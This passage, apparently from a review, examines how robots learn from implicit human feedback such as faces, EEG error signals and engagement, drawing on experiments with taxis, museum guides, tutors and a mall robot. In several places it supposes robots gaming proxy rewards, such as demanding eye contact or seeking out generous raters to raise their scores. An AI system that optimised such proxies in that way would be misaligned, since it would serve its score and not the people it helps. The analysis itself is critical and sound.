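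All the visitors knew they were teaching the program, but the researchers told only two of the four groups that it would also learn from their facial expressions. It actually learned only from the keys they pressed. Two groups saw a leaderboard that compared their program with those of the family members or friends training beside them. Afterwards, the researchers used a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press. They tested it only on people whose faces were not in its training data.

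| Group | People | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 154 | 78% |

The group with keys only is the closest to implicit feedback, since these people had no reason to make faces at the screen. Their 66 per cent accuracy is well above the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guesses. The whole experiment covered about 207,000 key presses. The leaderboard made faces slightly easier to read than the instruction to use them did. This is encouraging for the abundance argument because it suggests that people become more expressive when they care about the result, even if nobody asks them to.

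In the earlier calculation, a robot needed about 105 occasions to judge an action from smiles, but only two presses of a button. If the network's readings were independent and equally accurate for good and bad, it would need about 14 clips at 66 per cent accuracy, or about four at 78 per cent, to become equally confident. Two seconds of a whole face can therefore be much more informative than the presence of a smile. But the key press marked when the person was making a judgement. A robot in a kitchen would have to work that out without a key press, and most of the faces it saw would belong to people who weren't judging it.

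Li and colleagues then tested whether the guesses could teach the program to play. They replayed each visitor's session, replaced the key presses with the network's guesses, and regularly stopped to let the program play 20 games. In three of the groups, the program did only a little better than one trained on random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, it scored around 10. A program trained on the same visitors' key presses, reduced to "good" or "bad", scored around 20.

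Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. When Li trained the program himself, it scored 120 after 12 attempts. One reason for the low scores is that many visitors later taught tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points, and their programs unlearned how to run towards the finish. A program that used the original key presses, with their different weights, recovered from this, but the one that used only "good" and "bad" did not. So even a system that read faces perfectly would lose useful information if it reported only whether the person approved.

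The replay was also easier than a live test because the recorded situations came from a program that the visitors had steered with their keys. A program that learned from faces alone would create new problems for itself whenever it misread one. Li and colleagues considered a live test premature, partly because a trainer's smile may have nothing to do with the program.

### Learning from people with money at stake

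Cui and colleagues ran a live test without key presses. Their method, EMPATHIC, has two stages. In the first, the researchers arrange for people to want a known outcome and train a mapping on their facial reactions. In the second, an agent uses the mapping to infer unknown rewards.

In the first stage, each of the 17 participants began with 12 dollars in poker chips, paid 4 dollars to lease a simulated taxi for each of three rounds, and gained or lost chips according to its earnings. They chose what their taxi looked like, which had no effect on its driving but might make them care more about it. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes", so the participants did not know they were providing feedback for a machine. The taxi switched unpredictably between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, partly to provoke reactions.

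Software measured the movements of each participant's face and head. After each pick-up or crash, a neural network used a series of these measurements to estimate the probability of each possible value for the event (+6, −1 or −5 dollars). The network received no information about the taxi, the map or the objects. With that information, it could have simply learned that passengers are good, which would be useless in a task without passengers.

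In the second stage, the agent has to work out which object has which value. Three objects and three values allow six possible rankings. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely and updates its belief after each event:

P(ranking) ∝ earlier P(ranking) × probability that the mapping gives to the value this ranking assigns to the event

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the mapping converts the viewer's expression into a 50 per cent chance of +6, 30 per cent of −1 and 20 per cent of −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the mapping gives 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The correct ranking, with passengers at +6 and parked cars at −5, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores for all six rankings add up to 0.71, so the probability of the correct one rises from 17 per cent to 0.25 ÷ 0.71, or 35 per cent. The taxi drives according to the most likely ranking, so its driving improves as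 the estimated ranking becomes more accurate.

Cui and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and averages 0 for random guesses. The six researchers who had tried to read the faces averaged 0.21, and the best scored 0.57. The neural network did significantly better than chance on rounds it had not trained on, although it had trained on other rounds with the same people. It tended to do badly with the participants whom the researchers also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's facial expressions reveal little.

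In the live test, ten new people each watched the taxi for one round while it learned from their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that drove at random. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end of the round led to the best behaviour, but its probability was high in only three. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers had recruited friends and tested them at home without payment or a practice round. The method worked without money at stake, which counts in its favour, although friends may have been more willing than strangers to watch closely.

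This is good evidence that a machine can improve from live facial reactions without a key or a programmed reward. But the taxi learned only a little. It already knew which three kinds of object mattered and what the three possible values were, and it could plan a good route for any ranking. It only had to choose one of six rankings, which takes at most 2.6 bits of information. Cui and colleagues did not compare faces with buttons, but someone with a reliable "good" button could have singled out the passengers after a pick-up or two. The household robot's problem is harder because it does not start with a list of what matters. It would have to discover that the woman winced because of the wine left in the glass.

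The mapping was also better at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones than bad outcomes from worse ones. People reacted to losing 1 dollar much as they did to losing 5. In a test with recorded faces, the agent had the most trouble when it initially assigned a 90 per cent probability to a ranking that swapped the two penalties. A household robot with the same weakness might learn that people dislike both spilled water and a broken decanter, but not which one to risk if it had to choose.

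Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from faces, including the action value, the advantage, and whether each action was the best available. None of these models did better on new data than one that always gave the average. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people's reactions express an advantage. Two faces a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, while the correct answer may change completely from one step to the next, and the researchers suspect that this is why training failed.

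To test whether the mapping worked beyond the taxi task, the researchers applied it to people watching a physical robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven attempts from a set of eight. They earned $2 when the arm recycled a can and lost $1 when it recycled anything else. The researchers averaged how positive each person's face seemed during an attempt, then averaged across people. Ordering the eight attempts by this score gave a rank correlation of 0.70 with their true order (p = 0.034).

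So some of what the mapping had learned carried over to a different task. But the arm learned nothing, because the researchers had programmed all eight movements. The result also depended on combining reactions from up to 14 people who were already in the training data. In both tasks, people had nothing to do but watch. Cui and colleagues note that people in real settings are often busy with their own tasks, so a robot would also have to infer which of their reactions were about it.

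### Error signals in the brain

People can hide what they think of a robot or just not show it, so some researchers look for reactions that are harder to control. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices an error, their own or another's, the voltage dips and then rises in a pattern called an error-related potential. Poole and Lee place the dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and the rise at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Other brain activity partly hides the pattern, so their illustration averages 185 trials from one person. A robot has to detect it in a single trial, which requires a decoder trained on labelled examples.

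The signal arrives quickly, which makes credit assignment much easier than with visible reactions, which were slow among the coffee robot's customers. But the signal mainly shows that someone has noticed a mistake. It may also partly reflect surprise, because a related brain response at around 300 milliseconds grows larger as events become rarer, and researchers usually make errors less common than correct actions. If so, a family used to dropped forks might produce a weaker signal even if they minded just as much.

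Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, used people's brain responses to right and wrong movements to train three devices, and the method worked for several targets. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to a physical robot arm. Seven people directed the arm with hand gestures, and it had to learn which gesture meant left, right or forward. Its only reward during the session came from the person's EEG, and was 1 if the decoder found no error signal and 0 if it found one.

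With right and wrong actions weighted equally, the decoder classified these responses with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for chance. Over 60 actions, the arm got an average of 92 per cent right without users having to say or press anything to correct it. Choosing at random among three actions would get 33 per cent right.

However, the researchers had first shown the arm three examples of each gesture from another person, with perfect simulated feedback, so some of the 92 per cent reflects this head start. Two other results are clearer evidence of learning. In a simulated version with 90 actions, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half than in the first. One participant also trained the robot without the head start, and learning was still stable. The researchers did not compare feedback from brain signals with feedback from a button.

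The participants did not have to grade the arm deliberately, but each had to wear a cap with 64 electrodes and first watch about 48 minutes of programmed movements so that the researchers could train a decoder for that person. In that time, someone pressing buttons could teach a robot a great deal. The argument that feedback is abundant therefore fits brain signals poorly unless people already wear the equipment for another reason.

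Across 13 studies in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87 per cent. All of the studies took place in laboratories. In one, a humanoid robot chose one of three objects, and a person tried to guess which from the movement of its gaze. As the robot adapted to the person's error signals, correct guesses rose from 33 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent within 10 to 40 trials. The person could also learn, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the robot's adaptation alone.

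The review also describes experiments in which boredom or a demanding mental task weakened the error signal. This is a serious problem for a robot that treats the absence of the signal as approval. If its owner is reading a book while the robot puts plates in the wrong cupboard, the decoder may detect no error signal and reward the robot for each misplaced plate.

### From live people to recordings

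More recent experiments use harder tasks, but with recorded feedback instead of live feedback. The simulated arm described at the start, which learned to move an object past obstacles, also appears in Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025). Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time when it received decoded brain responses together with a sparse task reward. It never succeeded with the sparse reward alone, and it succeeded 54 per cent of the time with a dense reward that engineers had designed.

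Kim describes the results from brain responses and the dense reward as comparable. The results varied widely between runs, but a gap of 15 percentage points could matter in practice. The experiment did not test feedback given by pressing buttons, so it cannot show whether brain responses work better or worse than deliberate feedback.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a physical robot in an earlier experiment. To guide the arm with their responses, a program would have to play back an error response whenever the arm made a mistake, which would require a separate rule for what counts as a mistake. If the program played the recordings in order, they would carry no information about what the arm had just done. Kim does not explain how the recordings were matched to the movements. A run with shuffled recordings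 would show how much of the improvement came from the brain responses and how much from adding another reward.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, again used recordings and a simulated arm. Its results depended heavily on the weight given to brain responses in the total reward. The arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the responses, 37 per cent when their weight was 0.3, and 14 per cent when it was 0.5. In the thesis, the highest weight tried, 0.7, had worked best.

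The two experiments also turned the probability of an error, p, into a reward in different ways. The thesis used 1 − p, which is never negative, so even a likely mistake gets a small reward. The follow-up used 0.5 − p, which is negative when an error is more likely than not. At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. Kim, Shin and Jang think it became too cautious. A signal that mostly marks errors may be more useful for teaching a robot what to avoid than how to finish a job.

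In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) also trained a simulated robot on recordings, but their recordings paired each brain measurement with the robot action the person was watching or controlling. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow in the brain and responds more slowly than EEG. People who cannot speak or move easily could still give feedback this way. The researchers used data from 21 people to train a decoder to detect whether an action was close to the best available, then tried several ways of using its output.

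Adding the decoded signal to the robot's reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the robot's estimates of the action value Q clearly improved learning, as long as the robot received the data early in training. The improvement shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output. This check, which the thesis lacks, provides good evidence that the decoded signal caused some of the improvement.

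However, Santaniello and colleagues used a program to label each action by comparing it with a nearly optimal policy, and they acknowledge that the person watching may have judged the action differently. A designer who had such a policy for clearing a table would not need brain signals to teach a robot the task. The decoder would be useful if it also worked on tasks without such a policy, but the study did not test this. It also did not compare brain signals with other kinds of human feedback.

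### Adding context and corrections

Reactions may be more useful when combined with other information. In another experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, a robot chose targets for drilling while a person watched. An error signal in the person's EEG prompted the system to look for a correcting hand gesture, which it detected from the muscles. The robot reached the right target 97 per cent of the time, although the EEG decoder was only 54 per cent accurate in a test with two people. The deliberate gestures probably explain most of the robot's success. Like the assembly robot that asked whether everything was going to plan, this system used a weak reaction to decide when to seek a stronger signal.

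Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so they might be able to use the situation to recognise that someone is laughing out of embarrassment or frowning about a phone call. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) tested 13 models, without giving them worked examples, on what people mean when they respond with silence, a facial expression or a movement. The models chose among five interpretations, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

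This tests an ability a robot would need, but it is several steps away from learning a task. The models answered written questions rather than interpreting a live face. A written description such as "she smiled" also leaves out the timing that helped a computer distinguish frustrated smiles from delighted ones. The models tested include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

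A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, could process images of the person and the robot together. This would provide the context that the EMPATHIC mapping lacks, but it would also bring back the problem that Cui and colleagues avoided by hiding the task. If the images show a broken glass, the model can rate the robot's action as bad without using anyone's facial expression. The robot would then learn from the model's assessment, which may be sensible but is not the owner's approval. Researchers could test for this by pairing the same robot action with different human reactions and checking whether the model's rating changed.

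## What does a robot learn when attention is the reward?

Reading approval from a face is hard because the robot has to work out both what the person feels and what caused the feeling. Designers of social robots, which talk, teach or entertain, often use engagement instead, meaning how much attention and participation a person gives the robot. The robot estimates engagement and learns to keep it high. Attention is easier to detect than approval, but it does not show whether the person is pleased.

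### Turning attention into a number

Researchers define engagement in different ways. *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals for Measuring Cross-Dataset Cue Transfer in Human-Robot Interaction Anticipation* (2026) describes it as the process by which partners establish and maintain a connection. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a person's willingness to keep interacting with a robot. A camera can't observe either one directly, so a robot has to rely on measurable proxies, which can differ from what the designer cares about.

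Hriscu and colleagues' robot used three proxies for engagement: the estimated direction of the person's face, the direction of their torso, and the distance from their head to the robot. Software located the face and joints in each camera image and treated the torso as pointing at right angles to the line between the shoulders. The robot combined the three proxies into an engagement score, which it used to judge whether the person wanted to talk. Other robots count how often people speak or how long they stay, or use a trained model that converts video directly into a score.

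Such models are better at judging some people than others. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 13 teams tried to reproduce human judgements of engagement from moment to moment. For adults in conversation, the best average score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. For children playing with a robot, the best scores were 0.58 for engagement with the task and 0.46 for social engagement. The children's scores use a different measure with the same range, so the comparison is rough. The children's scores may also be too high, because the test left out moments on which the human judges disagreed.

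The two scores for children measure different things. A child absorbed in a game who ignores the robot is highly engaged with the task but not with the robot. A robot rewarded for social engagement would have an incentive to interrupt the game.

A clear advantage of engagement over smiles and button presses is that a robot can measure it continuously, even when nobody reacts to anything in particular. However, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* that social signals seldom change suddenly, which can slow learning.

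### A museum guide that learned to keep its visitors

Holding people's interest is often part of a social robot's job. Lindsey, a guide robot in an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England, gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days, but visitors completed only about 18 per cent of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) tried to improve on this in *Learning on the Job* by using engagement as the reward.

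Until December 2021, Lindsey led visitors past five or six exhibits in a fixed order and asked at each one whether they wanted to hear more. From then on, it could choose the order and decide whether to add detail. About once a second, a model estimated the visitors' engagement from the robot's head camera. Lindsey averaged these estimates over each action, classed the result as low, medium or high, and received a random reward from the matching third of the range between 0 and 1. Its learning algorithm gave a bonus to actions it had seldom tried. The bonus shrank with experience, so Lindsey explored widely at first and later concentrated on the actions that had earned high rewards.

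Over the eight weeks in which the robot learned, visitors saw 22.8 per cent more exhibits per tour than before, and the share of completed tours rose by over 30 per cent. If that share was still about 18 per cent beforehand, it rose to around 23 per cent, so most visitors still left early. The researchers then brought back the fixed tours for two weeks, and both figures returned to their old levels. This is good evidence that the new tours caused the improvement, but weaker evidence that learning from engagement did, because the new tours also dropped the question about hearing more. Comparison with a robot that chose the order and amount of detail at random would have shown how much the learning contributed.

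Detected engagement fell during the learning phase. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have made the model less accurate. That would explain the drop only if visitors wore fewer masks in the following two weeks, when detected engagement was higher again. Alternatively, bored visitors who would previously have left may have stayed and lowered the average.

The reward may also have contributed. Every action earned some reward, and the algorithm added up the rewards for the whole tour without discounting. An action with high engagement earned about 0.83 on average and one with medium engagement 0.5, so six actions with high engagement would earn about 5, while twelve with medium engagement would earn about 6. A robot with this reward should therefore prefer a long, moderately engaging tour to a short, highly engaging one. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that the reward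 favours longer tours. This may not be a problem for a museum that wants visitors to see more exhibits, but the study did not test whether visitors enjoyed the tours more or remembered more archaeology.

### A comedian that learned from laughter

Making people laugh is closer to the purpose of a joke than holding their attention is to the purpose of a tour. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) had a robot called Reeti perform for 24 students, one at a time. Reeti chose between grimaces, funny sounds, three types of joke, and combinations of these. From the punchline onwards, software estimated the probabilities that the listener was smiling and that they were laughing aloud, and the reward was the average of the two. Each student saw 25 turns from a version that learned from this reward and 25 from a version that chose at random. Half of them saw the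 learning version first.

Over both sessions, the learning version amused the students no more than the random one. After seeing this, the researchers compared only the first sessions, in which the 12 students with the learning version smiled and laughed significantly more than the other 12 (p = 0.02). Those 12 also remained more amused in the second session, when Reeti chose at random. Weber and colleagues attribute this to a good first impression, but the same pattern would appear if those students smiled more readily. The two groups gave similar ratings of their own sense of humour, but that does not rule out this explanation. A recording of how much each student smiled before the jokes began would have helped.

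Learning also made the act more repetitive. The learning version used the same kind of action seven or more times in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the random version. Students sometimes found the random version funnier, and Weber and colleagues think its variety was the reason. Reeti took account of how much the listener was smiling and laughing, but not of which kinds of joke it had just told, so it could respond to boredom only after the laughter had faded.

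### Tutors that learned from children's faces

A tutor needs a child's attention, but only as a means to learning. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, tested a furry robot called Tega that played a Spanish vocabulary game with preschool children. Software estimated two quantities from the child's face. One was valence, v, which measures how positive the expression is and runs from −100 to 100. The other was engagement, e, which runs from 0 to 100. The robot's reward was

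r = 0.4 × (v + 100) ÷ 2 + 0.6 × e

If a child had a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50, Tega would receive a reward of 24 + 30 = 54. The robot used these rewards to learn when to act excited, thoughtful, frustrated or bored with each child.

The researchers then compared the ten seconds before and after each of Tega's gestures. Several gestures changed the children's valence, but only a long yawn changed their engagement, which made up 60 per cent of the reward. The yawn lowered engagement while raising valence, the other part of the reward.

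Thirty-four children took part over two months, but the comparison included only nine with the learning robot and nine with a robot that kept its original rules. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other (p = 0.025). The children learned some Spanish, mainly the words they heard most often. Gordon and colleagues do not compare how much the two groups learned, so the study cannot show whether more cheerful children learned more.

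Three years later, researchers from the same laboratory made children's learning half of the reward, with engagement as the other half. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues had Tega tell stories to children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. The robot asked questions during each story and then invited the child to retell it.

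The engagement half of the reward depended on whether the child answered a question and how animated the child's face was, compared with that child's own range. From the least animated quarter of that range to the most, the score rose in steps of 25, from 25 to 100 if the child answered and from −100 to −25 if the child did not. The learning half depended on the child's retelling of the story. It was −100 if the child used no matching phrase from the story, and +100 for a matching phrase that combined an unfamiliar word with grammar at or above the child's level.

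A fully engaged child who answers every question but repeats nothing from the story gives the robot a reward of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. A calmer child, with n at 2, who answers and then uses a new word in a demanding sentence gives it 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. Tega could not do well just by entertaining the children. The engagement half of the reward also gave it a reason not to choose the hardest story every time.

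Park and colleagues divided 67 children into three groups. One heard stories that Tega chose for each child, one heard a fixed series from the same robot, and one had no robot. The researchers put 25 unfamiliar words, such as "donned" instead of "put on", into some of the stories and tested the children on them with pictures. Before the stories, all three groups got about three quarters of the answers wrong, as they would by guessing among four pictures. After up to eight weekly sessions, the average error rate was 51 per cent with personalised stories, 61 per cent with the fixed series and 75 per cent without a robot. The difference between the two robot groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

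This is the best evidence from these robots that the outcome that matters can improve along with engagement. Children with personalised stories had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and leaned towards the robot more often. But they also leaned back more often, so some of the movement may have been fidgeting. Their skin conductance was higher even during the opening chat, which was the same for both groups. The larger problem is that the robot was rewarded directly for the children's learning as well as their engagement. Without a group whose robot was rewarded for engagement alone, the study cannot show that engagement caused any of the improvement.

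### The cost of seeking attention

Engagement can also stay the same while the service gets worse in other ways. Hriscu and colleagues asked 32 people to act as nurses and prepare a tray of food, drink and pills for a patient, with a robot to help. Each person did the task with two versions of the robot. One version followed them, offered help when they turned or moved, and sometimes responded to speech with "I would appreciate it if you look at me when we are talking". The other answered them whichever way they were facing. It spoke unprompted only when they turned towards it or reached a place where they might need help.

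On a questionnaire, participants rated their engagement almost the same with the insistent robot (3.64) as with the selective one (3.57), but they rated the insistent robot as much more intrusive, at 2.88 out of 5 compared with 1.91. Fourteen participants preferred the insistent robot and 15 preferred the selective one. Some of those who preferred the insistent robot admitted that it was intrusive but enjoyed its company.

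Neither robot learned from its score, which depended partly on the distance between person and robot and on whether the person was facing it. A robot that did might learn to roll closer and demand eye contact, which would raise its score without making it more helpful. Hriscu and colleagues argue that robots should regulate engagement instead of maximising it. That seems right for any job in which the person has something else to attend to, such as clearing a table, which a robot may do well without the guests noticing it at all.

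### One robot and three definitions of success

Each learning robot so far had a single reward, so the results cannot show how a different reward would have changed what it learned. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested this with Sota, a 28-centimetre robot they placed beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. Sota gave directions and chatted with visitors in over 1,400 encounters. It had six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

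The researchers compared three rewards, each of which counted an encounter as a success or a failure. The first required the visitor to rate the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet. The second required the conversation to end with a goodbye or thanks. The third required at least two turns, meaning the visitor spoke, Sota replied, and the visitor spoke again. They planned to collect 480 interactions per reward. Sota would try every style five times and then learn from the other 450.

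To choose a style, Sota used Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose success rates are unknown. The program counts each style's successes and failures and uses them to form a probability distribution for its true success rate. In a common version, this is

success rate ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. Before each conversation, the program draws one random number from each style's distribution and uses the style with the highest number. A style with few tries has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high number and is used again, which rarely happens to a style with many failures.

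In the goodbye condition, for example, normal-concise speech succeeded in four of its first five tries and fast-detailed speech in none. With the formula above, their distributions would be Beta(5, 2) and Beta(1, 6). A draw from the second would exceed a draw from the first less than 1% of the time.

Song and colleagues also ran Sota for 450 encounters with styles chosen at random. The table shows the success rates of both versions, with the learning version's number of tries in brackets. The random version tried each style 72 to 78 times.

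| Style | High rating, learning | High rating, random | Goodbye, learning | Goodbye, random | Two turns, learning | Two turns, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% (44) | 41.9% | 33.3% (96) | 27.0% | 59.6% (198) | 40.5% |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% (39) | 40.3% | 0% (9) | 29.2% | 25.0% (8) | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% (98) | 62.8% | 39.2% (148) | 24.4% | 55.6% (99) | 47.4% |
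| Normal, detailed | 60.8% (240) | 56.6% | 36.2% (105) | 43.4% | 50.0% (18) | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% (16) | 73.7% | 38.6% (114) | 50.0% | 44.4% (27) | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% (43) | 71.6% | 0% (8) | 47.3% | 59.8% (117) | 75.7% |

The learning version learned to favour different speaking styles depending on the reward. With ratings as the reward, it favoured normal speed, with little difference between concise and detailed answers. With goodbyes, it favoured normal-concise speech, but by only 0.6 percentage points over fast-concise. With the reward for two turns, it favoured slow-concise and fast-detailed speech. Slow-concise speech was thus among the best styles for keeping a conversation going, although only 41 per cent of the visitors who rated it rated it highly.

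Song and colleagues suggest that a slow, brief robot may seem more approachable and prompt people to ask clarifying questions. If so, some of the extra turns may have come from visitors whose first question was not fully answered. A reward for two turns would count both interested and confused visitors as successes.

### How far to trust the mall results

Sota relied on people to supply all of these rewards. Visitors entered their ratings on the tablet, while three of the researchers watched the conversations live and decided by majority vote whether there had been a goodbye or two turns. The study therefore cannot show that a robot can read such cues, but it is a cleaner test of the choice of reward because errors in face or speech recognition cannot explain the differences.

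Some styles' low success rates are based on very few tries. In the goodbye condition, Sota tried slow-detailed speech nine times and fast-detailed speech eight times, and neither ever succeeded. Thompson sampling is designed to stop using styles that seem poor, which saves visitors from bad service but leaves little evidence about how poor those styles are. In the random sample, fast-detailed speech led to a goodbye 47.3 per cent of the time. If its true rate had been the same in the learning condition, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been 0.6 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of visitors probably behaved differently.

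There is good reason to expect that they did, because the random version ran mostly on holidays and the learning version mostly on weekdays. Fast-concise speech had the lowest share of high ratings in the learning condition and the highest in the random one. Fast speech scored highest on all three rewards in the random sample.

Across all six styles combined, the random version received high ratings in 58.0 per cent of encounters, compared with 57.3 per cent for the learning version. It also did about one percentage point better on goodbyes and on two turns. Song and colleagues rightly warn that the different days make this an unfair comparison. Still, the study provides no evidence that learning improved the service.

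The main conclusion is also weaker because each reward had its own set of visitors, who may account for some of the differences between the learned styles. The random sample allows a fairer comparison because all three measures cover the same encounters. In that sample, fast speech ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other styles varies. Normal-concise speech, for example, ranks third for ratings and last for goodbyes. The choice of reward therefore still matters, but probably less than the learned styles suggest.

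### Choosing what to count

A visitor who asks for the toilets, gets clear directions and hurries off has received excellent service, but the exchange would count as a failure under the rewards for goodbyes and for two turns. Ratings are biased in a different way, since people on their own in the mall gave lower ratings than groups did. Sota stayed in one place and could not choose its visitors, but a mobile robot could raise its average rating by approaching groups and avoiding people who were alone.

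Combining several cues can prevent some of these mistakes. Park and colleagues' reward, for example, gave no credit when a child was enthralled but repeated nothing. But someone has to choose the cues and decide how much each one counts. Gordon and colleagues gave engagement a weight of 0.6, and Park and colleagues gave it 0.5. Song and colleagues counted only ratings of 6 or 7 as successes, because visitors in their earlier studies had tended to rate robots generously. The right numbers depend on what the robot is for, so people's reactions alone cannot determine them, and the designer still has to write part of the reward function by hand.

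A designer can check the choice of reward by measuring an outcome that is not part of it. Park and colleagues did this with a picture test of vocabulary. For Lindsey, a short quiz at the museum exit about the exhibits would show whether visitors who stayed longer had also learned more.

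## Does approval carry over to other people, tasks and places?

A robot sold to ten thousand households has to arrive able to read the reactions of people it has never met, during chores its designers never filmed, because the company can't run a vocabulary test or a museum quiz in each home to check what it has learned. The argument from abundance depends on this ability, since its last premise is that reactions remain useful across tasks and people. Few studies have tested this premise directly, and most of them changed only the person.

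### Strangers' faces

Parreira, Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, showed the same 30 short videos to 29 people online, whose own webcams filmed them, and to 30 people in a laboratory. Two thirds of the videos showed a person or a robot failing at something. For each group, the researchers trained a neural network to tell from a single frame of a viewer's face whether a failure had just happened. They then tested each network on other frames of the same people, on new people from the same group, and on the other group.

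| Training group | Same people | New people, same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 95–99.9% | 48% | 44–45% |
| Laboratory | 89–99.7% | 55% | 54–57% |

A program that always answered "no failure" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, so both networks were useless outside the group of people they had trained on. They did no better than guessing on new people even in the same setting, so the change of room and camera can explain little of the fall from 99.9 to 45 per cent.

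The near-perfect scores are also suspect because the researchers split the frames at random, so the networks, like the neckband detector, may partly have recognised moments they had seen in training. The scores rose as the researchers took more frames per second, which fits this explanation. The test on strangers showed that the networks had probably never learned to read faces in general.

A method that uses timing might do better. These networks saw only still frames, and timing helped a computer tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, gave competing teams raw video, which allowed a wider range of methods than the ready-made measurements supplied in earlier contests. For the first task, the organisers trained a baseline program on 36 people and tested whether it could tell if nine others were watching a failure. With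 failures and successes weighted equally, it was right 50.4 per cent of the time. In the second task, viewers saw clips that stopped just before the outcome, and the program had to tell whether they expected a good or bad ending. Given one viewer who expected a good ending and one who expected a bad ending, the baseline ranked them correctly 56 per cent of the time. Three teams beat a baseline in at least one task, but the organisers do not report by how much.

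Strangers' faces are not always this hard to read. Museum visitors pressed keys to judge a program playing Super Mario, and the network that inferred from their faces which key they had pressed did clearly better than chance on new people. However, it analysed their faces at the moment they were making a judgement.

### The price of getting to know someone

One remedy is to train the robot on data from its owner. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that its models could detect errors across varied interactions with the same individual, although it did not test them on new people. The neckband in "Why the face?" also improved greatly with a little of the wearer's data. But Parreira and colleagues had to exclude 5 of their 30 participants, for reasons including large earrings, a badly adjusted camera and erratic head movements.

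Calibration also needs labels. Researchers in a laboratory know which videos contain a failure, but at home somebody has to tell the robot which of its actions were mistakes before it can learn what the owner's face looks like after one. The owner could press a button for the first week, or the robot could make a few harmless mistakes on purpose. Either way, a signal that was supposed to take no effort burdens the household. The robot would also have to repeat the process for each new member, and a dinner guest would leave before it had finished.

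A robot can be accurate on average and still misread some people. The online group in the 2024 study were aged 19 to 37 and the laboratory group 21 to 78, but the researchers did not compare accuracy by age. They mention cultural differences as a possible cause of poor transfer but did not test for them. The Dutch and Chinese children smiled differently depending on whether they had company, which suggests that culture could matter, but they were playing a game, not training a robot.

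Disability could matter even more. Parkinson's disease, for example, can reduce facial movement, so a robot that took a still face for contentment could keep annoying someone who couldn't easily show it. Developers would have to test the robot separately with such users, because it could score well on average and still fail completely for them.

### Whose approval counts?

Even a robot that read everyone's reactions correctly would have to decide what to do when people disagreed. Suppose a woman grimaces at 40 per cent of the actions she dislikes, and her brother at 5 per cent of those he dislikes. A robot that adds up grimaces will give her dislikes eight times the weight of his. It could correct for this by comparing each person's reactions with their usual range, but it would need enough data to know that range.

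Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. A single policy tends to serve minorities poorly, while separate policies require a lot of feedback from each user. The manufacturer would also have to check thousands of separate policies for safety, which could be prohibitive for medical devices such as powered leg supports. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups with similar tastes and learns a reward model and a policy for each group.

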